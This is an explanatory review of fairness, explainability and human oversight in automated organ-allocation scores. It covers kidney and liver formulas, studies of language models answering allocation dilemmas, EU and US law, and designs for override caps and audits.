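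The transplant network banned race-adjusted estimates of kidney function for kidney candidates in 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to look for Black patients whom the adjustment had delayed and apply to restore their lost waiting time. Hospitals could recalculate the estimates from old laboratory results, which is easier than redoing a committee's past decisions.

The original Kidney Donor Risk Index also adjusted for race. It put the risk of failure 19.6% higher for a kidney from a Black donor than for an otherwise identical kidney, which led hospitals to discard more kidneys from Black donors. Dale and colleagues say the adjustment relied on outcome statistics and that no physiological cause for the difference had been identified. They describe a study of 66,987 transplants in which removing race lowered the index's c-statistic only from 0.640 to 0.639. In another study,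 replacing race with a test for variants of the APOL1 gene moved about 85% of kidneys from Black donors into a less risky category. The network dropped race from the index in 2024 without adding the APOL1 test.

Dale and colleagues are also wary of using sex as a variable, and worry that the 1.33 points MELD 3.0 adds for women could overcorrect. But the old formula scored women too low because it left sex out. We can learn little about a formula's fairness from which group variables it includes. It is more useful to check whether its predictions are equally accurate for each group, and then whether it predicts the right outcome.

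### Scores that don't match their aims

The second check is the main concern of Dale and colleagues' review of 127 articles. They argue that US scores follow inconsistent ethical principles, and that designers have focused on predictive performance without justifying their choice of what to predict. MELD ranks people by urgency, while kidney allocation uses expected survival, but only to match patients with the best 20% of kidneys. They question why the cutoff is 20%.

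The lung score used from 2005 to 2023 was meant to balance urgency against survival after the transplant. In a test on patients from 2015 to 2019, its urgency component ranked 72% of patients correctly, but its survival component ranked only 57% correctly. The survival component was therefore a poor guide to who would survive, whatever weight policymakers gave it. The survival component of the UK score barely varies between patients, which is a different fault with a similar result.

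Different organs may justify different allocation principles. Dialysis can keep a kidney patient alive for years, but no machine does the same for a patient with a failing liver, so urgency should probably count for more with livers. Using different principles for different organs is a problem only where nobody has given a reason for it.

### Does greater accuracy widen the gaps?

Making a formula more accurate may not make it fairer. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) argues that accuracy can make groups' chances more unequal when resources are scarce.

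In their model, two groups differ in average need by Δ, and each person gets a score that reflects need with accuracy ρ, from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). Only people above a cut-off t receive anything. When t is very high, the ratio between the two groups' chances of selection grows roughly as

exp(t × ρ × Δ)

Scarcity raises t and better prediction raises ρ, so each strengthens the other's effect. The table shows how many times more likely the needier group is to be selected than the other group. It uses the group averages from one of the simulations, which are half a standard deviation apart.

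| Share of people selected | Accuracy 0.5 | Accuracy 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 3.9 |

An inaccurate score selects some people almost at random, which gives the other group a better chance. Moon and colleagues call this an unintentional "equity buffer".

They found the same pattern in risk scores for 583 families at a Toronto child-welfare agency and for more than 135,000 US breast cancer patients. However, they varied accuracy by adding random noise to existing scores, and enough noise will shrink the gap between any two groups. The results confirm the arithmetic but don't show what happens when an agency adopts a better model.

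A wider gap isn't necessarily unfair, either. In the cancer data, the model predicted a 42% risk of death for Black patients and 33% for white patients, so a more accurate ranking would send more help to Black patients. Moon and colleagues accept that their result holds whether the gap is good or bad. If one group is sicker, and the aim is to help the sickest, adding noise would send organs to people who need them less.

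The argument is more troubling when the gap comes from a mistake in what the score measures. A precise version of the UK formula would apply the five-year limit to younger patients more strictly than an imprecise one. But correcting the limit would be better than keeping the formula imprecise, and a lottery among patients with similar scores would protect weaker groups more openly than accidental errors do.

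The model also covers only one round of selection. A UK liver patient who misses one offer remains eligible for the next, and about 60% of recent patients received a transplant within a year. Over many rounds, the gap between groups should be smaller than it is for any one liver, unless the patients passed over die before they get another chance.

### Language models as allocators

Formulas have stated weights, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pick up their values from training. Dickerson and colleagues tested those values by giving nine models the 14 kidney dilemmas that people had answered, 60 times each. Like the public, most models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they differed over patients with dependents. When nothing else differed, GPT-4o tended to choose the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the one with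 fewer.

Each model gave nearly the same answer every time and rarely chose a coin flip when that was an option. Like the formula's, their answers vary little but carry a bias that nobody chose. A hospital that switched suppliers could unintentionally change which patients it favoured. Training the models further on a small set of human answers brought their choices closer to the public's and made them express indecision more often, though still not in quite the same cases as people.

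These models are now old, and a later study found almost the opposite behaviour. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of patients in which one had drunk heavily, smoked, taken drugs or eaten badly. People and models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, at an average of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random. Letting the models reason for longer moved their judgments of responsibility closer to people's, but if anything made them more likely to choose at random.

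Newer models may account for some of the difference, but the questions also differed. Hosseini and colleagues told the models that one patient had lost the kidney because of a "negative attribute" and asked whether this was fair, which could easily make the choice look like discrimination. If so, a model's values depend partly on the wording of the case, and automation would bring back the framing effects it was meant to remove.

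A model that disagrees with the public may still be right. Someone who thinks that doctors shouldn't punish patients for smoking, for example, would prefer the models' answer. Both experiments used short fictional cases rather than real waiting lists, so they don't show how well a model would allocate organs. They do give good reason not to assume that a model shares the values of the people it serves.

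### Does automation only move the manipulation?

Even when there is no committee to persuade, a hospital can falsify the data, as German hospitals did when they reported dialysis sessions that never took place. A mistake in the formula can also reward false reporting. Under the UK's cancer error, leaving a tumour out of the record would have raised a patient's priority, although there is no evidence that anyone did this.

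This is a good objection to the idea that a formula ends manipulation, but it doesn't show that a formula is no better than a committee. An auditor can expose invented dialysis, but can't do much about a doctor who describes a moderately ill patient to a committee in alarming terms. Designers can also remove an input that is easy to manipulate, for every patient at once. The UK did so with inpatient status, though NHS Blood and Transplant doesn't say whether manipulation was the reason.

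Automation probably reduces the number of ways to cheat but makes the remaining ones more reliable, because a false entry works every time while a persuasive letter works only on some reviewers. Spreading priority over 28 inputs should also make changing any one of them less rewarding than switching a patient's device is under the US heart tiers, though a few inputs may still matter far more than the rest.

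### Rankings that nobody explains

Even an accurate ranking may be unfair if patients can't find out why they are low on it. The philosopher Alex John London disagrees, arguing that a medical AI system's proven accuracy matters more than whether anyone can explain it. He points out that doctors have long used treatments such as lithium without knowing how they work. Insisting on explanations could also mean using a less accurate system, and patients might die as a result.

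In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) accept that accuracy helps get the most from scarce organs. But they argue that a fair procedure must also be transparent, accountable and free of bias, and that unexplainable systems threaten all three. In their view, patients are owed reasons because the decision affects their health and must not be arbitrary. They add that accuracy and explainability don't always conflict, since some recent medical systems have achieved both.

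The comparison with lithium is weak for organ allocation. Patients take lithium hoping to benefit from it and can stop if it doesn't help, whereas a patient whom the software ranks second loses a liver to someone else and can't tell whether the ranking was right. Accuracy tests also can't show that a system is predicting the wrong thing. For example, the UK score could predict five-year survival perfectly and still be a bad measure of the years a young patient would gain.

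But the UK case also suggests that understanding a system's inner workings matters less than Rueda and colleagues imply. The score uses ordinary regression, which statisticians can inspect, yet the health service repeatedly told Meredith that she wouldn't understand it. A web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, helped her instead. By changing the entries, she could see how the score varied with age without following the mathematics. A calculator like this would work just as well for a system whose workings nobody understands.

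Only the people who chose the five-year limit can tell Meredith why they chose it, and they could do so however complicated the software was. The old system didn't necessarily give patients better reasons. Narayanan and colleagues write that doctors traditionally made these choices without much formal reasoning or accountability, so a patient passed over by a hospital team may have known even less than Meredith did.

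The UK review recommended an official calculator for patients and doctors. PSC Support considers the calculator necessary for any appeal, because patients can't challenge a score they haven't seen.

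## When should people be able to override an automated ranking, and under what controls?

An override is easiest to justify when someone knows an important fact about a patient that the ranking leaves out. Because the patient's own doctor has reason to exaggerate, someone else should check the claim, preferably before the patient moves up. Most people in a small UK survey wanted committees to be able to override rankings, and EU law will probably soon require human oversight of some allocation software. There is little evidence on which controls work. Random audits should deter manipulation, but only if auditors can tell when treatment was unnecessary.

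### What the public and clinicians want

In the UK survey by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, 87.2% of the 172 respondents wanted a transplant committee to be able to override AI in liver allocation. Although 82.0% expected AI to be less biased than people, 73.3% thought it less likely to consider the nuances of a case, and 61.6% thought it would dehumanise healthcare. Fewer respondents found AI acceptable in liver allocation (69.2%) than in medicine in general (84.3%).

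These views are compatible, since software could be fairer on average and still badly misjudge an unusual patient. But the override question doesn't show how often a committee should step in, or on what grounds, because people could have agreed whether they wanted the committee to correct rare errors or to approve every decision.

The survey was a pilot, and its respondents were online volunteers giving quick reactions to a complicated subject. Its margin of error is 7 percentage points, so even if the volunteers were typical, public acceptance could be anywhere from 62% to 76%. The acceptability question didn't offer a human decision-maker for comparison, which may have made the answers more favourable. Earlier studies repeatedly found that people prefer humans to computers for medical and moral decisions when all else is equal, though a study of kidney allocation found a fairly even split.

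Most respondents (72.7%) disagreed that AI allocation would make them less likely to donate their organs, but 10.5% (18 people) agreed. A 10% fall in donation would lead to many deaths, though some of those 18 might not have donated anyway.

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also cite interviews with clinicians at US transplant centres, who were "cautiously optimistic" about AI in liver allocation. Their concerns included explainability and fairness, but some thought AI's lack of emotion could be an advantage when evaluating patients.

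### European human rights law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a treaty on biomedicine with an additional protocol on transplantation. The protocol, which binds only the countries that have ratified it, requires "transparent, objective and duly justified rules" for allocation (Lebret, 2023, *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation*). A published procedure for exceptions could meet that standard, but an unrecorded favour to one patient would be hard to reconcile with it.

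The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all 46 Council of Europe member states, prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the rights it protects. The ban covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule harms a particular group, even if the harm is unintended. A state can defend such a rule by showing that the rule has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means.

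Under this test, the health service might be able to defend the five-year limit in the UK liver score, because the European Court of Human Rights examines differences by age less strictly than differences by sex or race. The error that lowered cancer patients' scores would probably be harder to defend, because a medical condition can count as a protected characteristic and a modelling mistake has no legitimate aim. A patient might still lose, since the court gives states wide discretion over scarce resources. In *Pentiacova and others v. Moldova*, for example, it rejected a complaint about inadequate state funding for dialysis.

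Discrimination law can also support exceptions, because states sometimes have to treat people differently when their situations differ significantly. A formula that ignores tumours may wrongly treat a patient with liver cancer like someone with the same blood results and no cancer. But the court finds a violation only if the effect on the group is particularly harmful, so this argument wouldn't help every patient whom a formula underrates.

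A model might rank both women and an ethnic minority fairly on average but still underrate women from that minority. Lebret points out that European courts don't formally recognise this kind of combined discrimination, although models that combine many variables can easily produce it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential services, including healthcare, and systems that triage emergency patients. The relevant part of the Act doesn't name organ allocation. The closest example in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is software that divides limited home-care hours among eligible people, which the draft classes as high-risk. An AI system that ranks patients for livers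 also rations care, with a scarcer resource, so it would probably be high-risk too if a public authority, or a body acting for one, used it.

Giving a person the final decision wouldn't change this, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. The European Commission would include software that only helps a case handler decide whether a healthcare application needs closer examination. A tool for flagging unusual exception requests, like the one UNOS researchers proposed, would therefore probably be high-risk in the EU.

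Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and disregard or reverse its output. EU data protection law also lets people contest some fully automated decisions and ask for a person to intervene.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as access to healthcare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. As of December 2026, no allocation system has to meet the requirements.

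Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. This could discourage authorities from improving their systems before then, since one that redesigned a flawed score in 2028 would have to comply at once instead of in 2030.

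The Act also covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system. MELD may not meet that definition, because people wrote it as a fixed formula. If it doesn't, a ranking learned from data could fall under different rules from MELD's ranking of the same patients, even if MELD made worse mistakes.

### The United States

The United States has a federal rule on organ allocation but no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Section 121.8 of the rule requires allocation policies to rest on sound medical judgement and preserve a hospital's right to decline an organ. It also calls for reviews of how hospitals apply the policies, before or after the fact as appropriate, so it seems to allow review boards to vote on heart exceptions before patients move up the ranking. Federal civil rights law prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal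 money.

US hospitals already have to support their use of a heart device with physiological measurements. Anagnostides and colleagues think this requirement still leaves too much room for manipulation.

### Review before the patient moves up

Many heart patients receive a transplant before anyone reviews their exception request. Reviewing requests first would stop hospitals from gaining by filing weak ones, but some patients could die during the delay.

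Status 2 would be a better place to start reviewing exceptions than status 1. Patients with status 2 exceptions usually wait longer for a heart, so a review of two or three days would take up a smaller share of their wait. Unjustified exceptions at status 2 also tend to move patients further up the list.

Reviewers could also judge requests without seeing the patient's name or race, or which hospital had applied. That would make it harder to favour a colleague's programme. The effect on racial bias is less clear, because heart clinicians' ratings in experiments differed little by the patient's race. Reviewers would still need the patient's age and sex to interpret some test results, and a specialist might recognise a patient with a rare disease anyway. Hiding these details also would not help a patient whose doctor never applied, or whose doctor's written case reflected a stereotype.

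Race should stay in the records even if reviewers don't see it. Lebret writes that human rights bodies encourage authorities to collect such data to check whether a policy disadvantages a group, but are suspicious of race as a variable in clinical predictions. The 2026 European Union regulation allows both the developers of high-risk AI and the organisations that use it to process sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. An auditor could then compare approval rates by race without showing race to the reviewers.

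### Coded reasons and fixed triggers

If doctors have to choose a specific reason for an override, researchers can test whether that reason is sound. Suppose 200 heart patients receive exceptions in a year because their heart muscle is too stiff for a pump. If they die waiting as often as other patients at the same status, the network could add the condition to the standard criteria. If they die much less often, it could stop approving such requests. Coemans and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because their data didn't include hospitals' reasons.

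Reason codes are much less useful when hospitals can choose "Other", as they often do when they remove heart candidates from the waiting list. Anagnostides and colleagues say the real reasons for those removals are effectively unverifiable. Hospitals would have less incentive to choose "Other" if they had to explain it in writing and those cases were reviewed more often. But hospitals can also learn what to claim from a list of accepted reasons, so reviewers would need test results or scans to support the chosen code.

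The network could replace judgement with a fixed trigger for skipping patients. Anagnostides and colleagues propose allowing open offers only when an organ meets set conditions, such as a certain time outside the body combined with other factors. The offer would then go to every hospital within a set distance, so staff couldn't favour one. This is simpler than Ashlagi and Roth's adaptive list but preserves less of the original ranking.

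A trigger restricts a procurement organisation only if someone else sets it. Mid-America Transplant chose its own time limit for open offers and later halved it. Time alone is a poor trigger, because an organisation can reach a time limit by working slowly. Requiring several refusals based on the organ's condition would make that harder. The fall in skipping after federal scrutiny suggests that organisations respond to monitoring, but it doesn't show how well a fixed trigger would work.

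### Limits on the number of overrides

Another option is to give each hospital a limited number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a decision-maker who has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period, a default rule gives a resource to the person in greatest need. The decision-maker sees how much more good the resource would do for someone else, and either uses an override or saves it.

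The best strategy is to override only when

gain now ≥ value of keeping one more override for later

When a decision-maker has one override and two periods left, saving the override is worth the average gain available in the last period. For example, suppose the default is right half the time, and overriding it gains 4 units the other half. Saving the override is then worth 2 units on average, so the decision-maker should use it at the first opportunity to gain 4.

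Now suppose that when the default is wrong, overriding it gains 1 unit in 90% of cases and 31 in the other 10%. The average gain is the same, but the decision-maker should save the override unless using it in the first case would gain 31. The chance of using it in the first period therefore falls from 50% to 5%.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases, the units used to measure gains don't affect how often a decision-maker should override. If every gain were ten times larger, the value of waiting would be too, so the decision-maker would override equally often. How often to override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains. If most overrides help a little and a few save a life, a good decision-maker waits for those few.

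One study compared a model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or scarcer transitional housing. A decision tree used 34 facts about each household to predict its usual placement, and any departure from that prediction counted as an override. The odds that caseworkers would place a household in a shelter instead of the predicted transitional housing were 19% lower after a week in which 4.4 more people than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

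These patterns fit the idea that people ration their discretion, but they don't show how a cap would work. The caseworkers had no fixed number of overrides, and the "rule" they departed from was one the researchers had reconstructed from the caseworkers' own habits. The Monday effect could also come from more complicated cases building up over the weekend.

The model assumes a decision-maker who wants to do the most good overall, but a transplant doctor requesting an exception wants to help one patient. A cap on exceptions would encourage hospitals to save them for the patients who would gain most from moving up, but those may not be the patients whom the ranking underrates most. Near the end of the year, a hospital with unused exceptions would also have little reason to hold back a weak request.

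Giving every hospital the same cap on exception requests would be unfair to those with unusual patients. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 candidates and may request 10 exceptions. Five patients at the first hospital have a strong case, as do 20 at the second. The first can use its five spare requests on weak cases, while the second has to abandon 10 strong ones. A safer rule would let hospitals exceed the limit but subject those that did to closer review.

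### How many cases would auditors need to check?

Audits could deter manipulation without limiting honest requests. Suppose manipulating a patient's priority is worth 10 units to a hospital, the medical harm costs it 2, and the penalty for getting caught is 100. If q is the chance of detection, manipulation pays only when

10 > 2 + 100q

so it stops paying once q is above 8%.

Auditors may need to check more than 8% of cases, because the chance of detecting manipulation is the share of cases they check multiplied by the chance that they recognise it when they see it.

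| Chance that an audit recognises manipulation | Share of cases to audit for an 8% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 80% | 10% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 5% | Impossible |

False dialysis reports probably belong near the top of the table, above unnecessary balloon pumps, which are harder to prove. Anagnostides and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a few random checks are enough to keep people honest. In organ allocation, whether a few checks are enough depends heavily on how well auditors can judge treatment.

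The workload would be manageable if audits covered only heart exceptions. Review boards handled about 5,000 applications a year between 2018 and 2025, so a 20% audit would mean checking about 1,000 a year. Auditors would need to compare each form with the hospital's records, since rereading the form would only repeat the board's work. Even with only an 8% chance of detecting each manipulated case, audits would have an 81% chance of catching a hospital at least once if it manipulated 20 patients' priority.

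### Defensive medicine

Auditors will also penalize some honest doctors by mistake. Suppose they check 20% of cases and wrongly condemn 5% of the justified treatments they check. An honest doctor then faces a 1% chance of a 100-unit penalty, or an expected penalty of 1 unit. If a pump would benefit a patient by less than that, the doctor has a reason not to use it. This is defensive medicine, in which doctors choose treatment partly to protect themselves.

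More accurate auditing helps, but doubling the penalty and halving the number of audits doesn't, because the expected penalty stays the same for both honest and dishonest doctors. If auditors recognised 80% of manipulation and wrongly condemned only 2% of justified treatments, they could check 10% of cases, and the expected penalty for an honest doctor would fall to 0.2 units.

Transplant centres may already behave defensively, since one failed operation can hurt their standing more than one success helps it. A national registry rates them twice a year on how many waiting patients die, how quickly patients get transplants and whether the transplanted organs survive for a year. The registry adjusts for risk, but Anagnostides and colleagues doubt that it adjusts enough.

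Small heart centres accept offers at a rate nearly 50% higher than large ones. Large centres receive many more offers and can wait for a better heart, so the difference isn't clear evidence that fear leads them to decline. Still, an audit penalty would add to the existing pressure on centres. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that badly designed audits could have unintended consequences, and they suggest monitoring performance continuously so that centres have no deadline to plan around.

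### Who answers for a death?

When a hospital team chooses among its own patients, its members can explain why they passed over a particular patient, but legal responsibility is harder to establish, as the acquittal of the Göttingen surgeon showed. With a review board, the hospital is responsible for the truth of its request and the reviewers are responsible for their votes, but five people who never meet the patient may each feel only slightly responsible.

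If nobody can override a formula, the people who chose its aim, tested it and approved it are mainly responsible for its results. Sarah Meredith's doctors couldn't change her position under the UK score, so blaming them for it would make little sense. The public body that runs a score should have to investigate complaints about it and correct mistakes, even if no employee handled the patient's case.

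Allowing overrides makes doctors responsible both for using them and for failing to use them, but the failures are less visible. If a doctor moves one patient up and another dies, the records contain the doctor's name and reason. If the doctor follows the ranking and a patient dies, people are more likely to blame the formula. A cautious doctor may therefore follow the ranking even after noticing a decisive fact that the formula omits. To counter this, auditors should also examine cases in which nobody overrode the ranking.

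*Beyond generic principles* (Primc, 2026) argues that allocation needs more explainability than decisions about one patient's care, even if this makes predictions less accurate. A patient might agree to let an opaque but accurate model help decide whether to accept an organ, but someone passed over for an organ because of a model's ranking has not agreed to its use.

Explaining individual predictions isn't enough either, because software might show that high bilirubin raised patient A's predicted risk without showing why A ranks above patient B. Primc adds that most machine-learning systems for transplantation are still in research or pilot stages, and that the structures needed to hold people accountable for them mostly don't exist yet. Before adopting an automated ranking, authorities should therefore decide who can suspend it if it is faulty and who must investigate the fault.

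### Is a person who rarely overrides a real check?

We can't tell from a low override rate whether reviewers are paying attention. Suppose a ranking is seriously wrong in 1% of cases. A perfect reviewer would make no overrides in 37% of batches of 100 cases, because those batches would contain no errors. In those batches, a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have the same record.

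A better test would give reviewers practice cases with some deliberately wrong scores. The software fault in Allegheny County created a similar test by accident, but staff there could compare each score with the caller's account. A transplant committee that sees only the data already in the formula is much less likely to notice that something is missing, and a doctor who knows one patient well usually knows nothing about the patient an override would move down.

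Having clinicians rank a sample of patients before they see the computed order would also help. In the Australian liver unit, clinicians using their own judgement disagreed with MELD on 32% of decisions. If clinicians disagreed that often when ranking patients independently but overrode the computed order only 1% of the time after seeing it, then seeing the order would be changing their judgement or discouraging them from acting on it. Following up the patients they disagreed about could show whether seeing the order had led clinicians to correct mistakes or to abandon good decisions.
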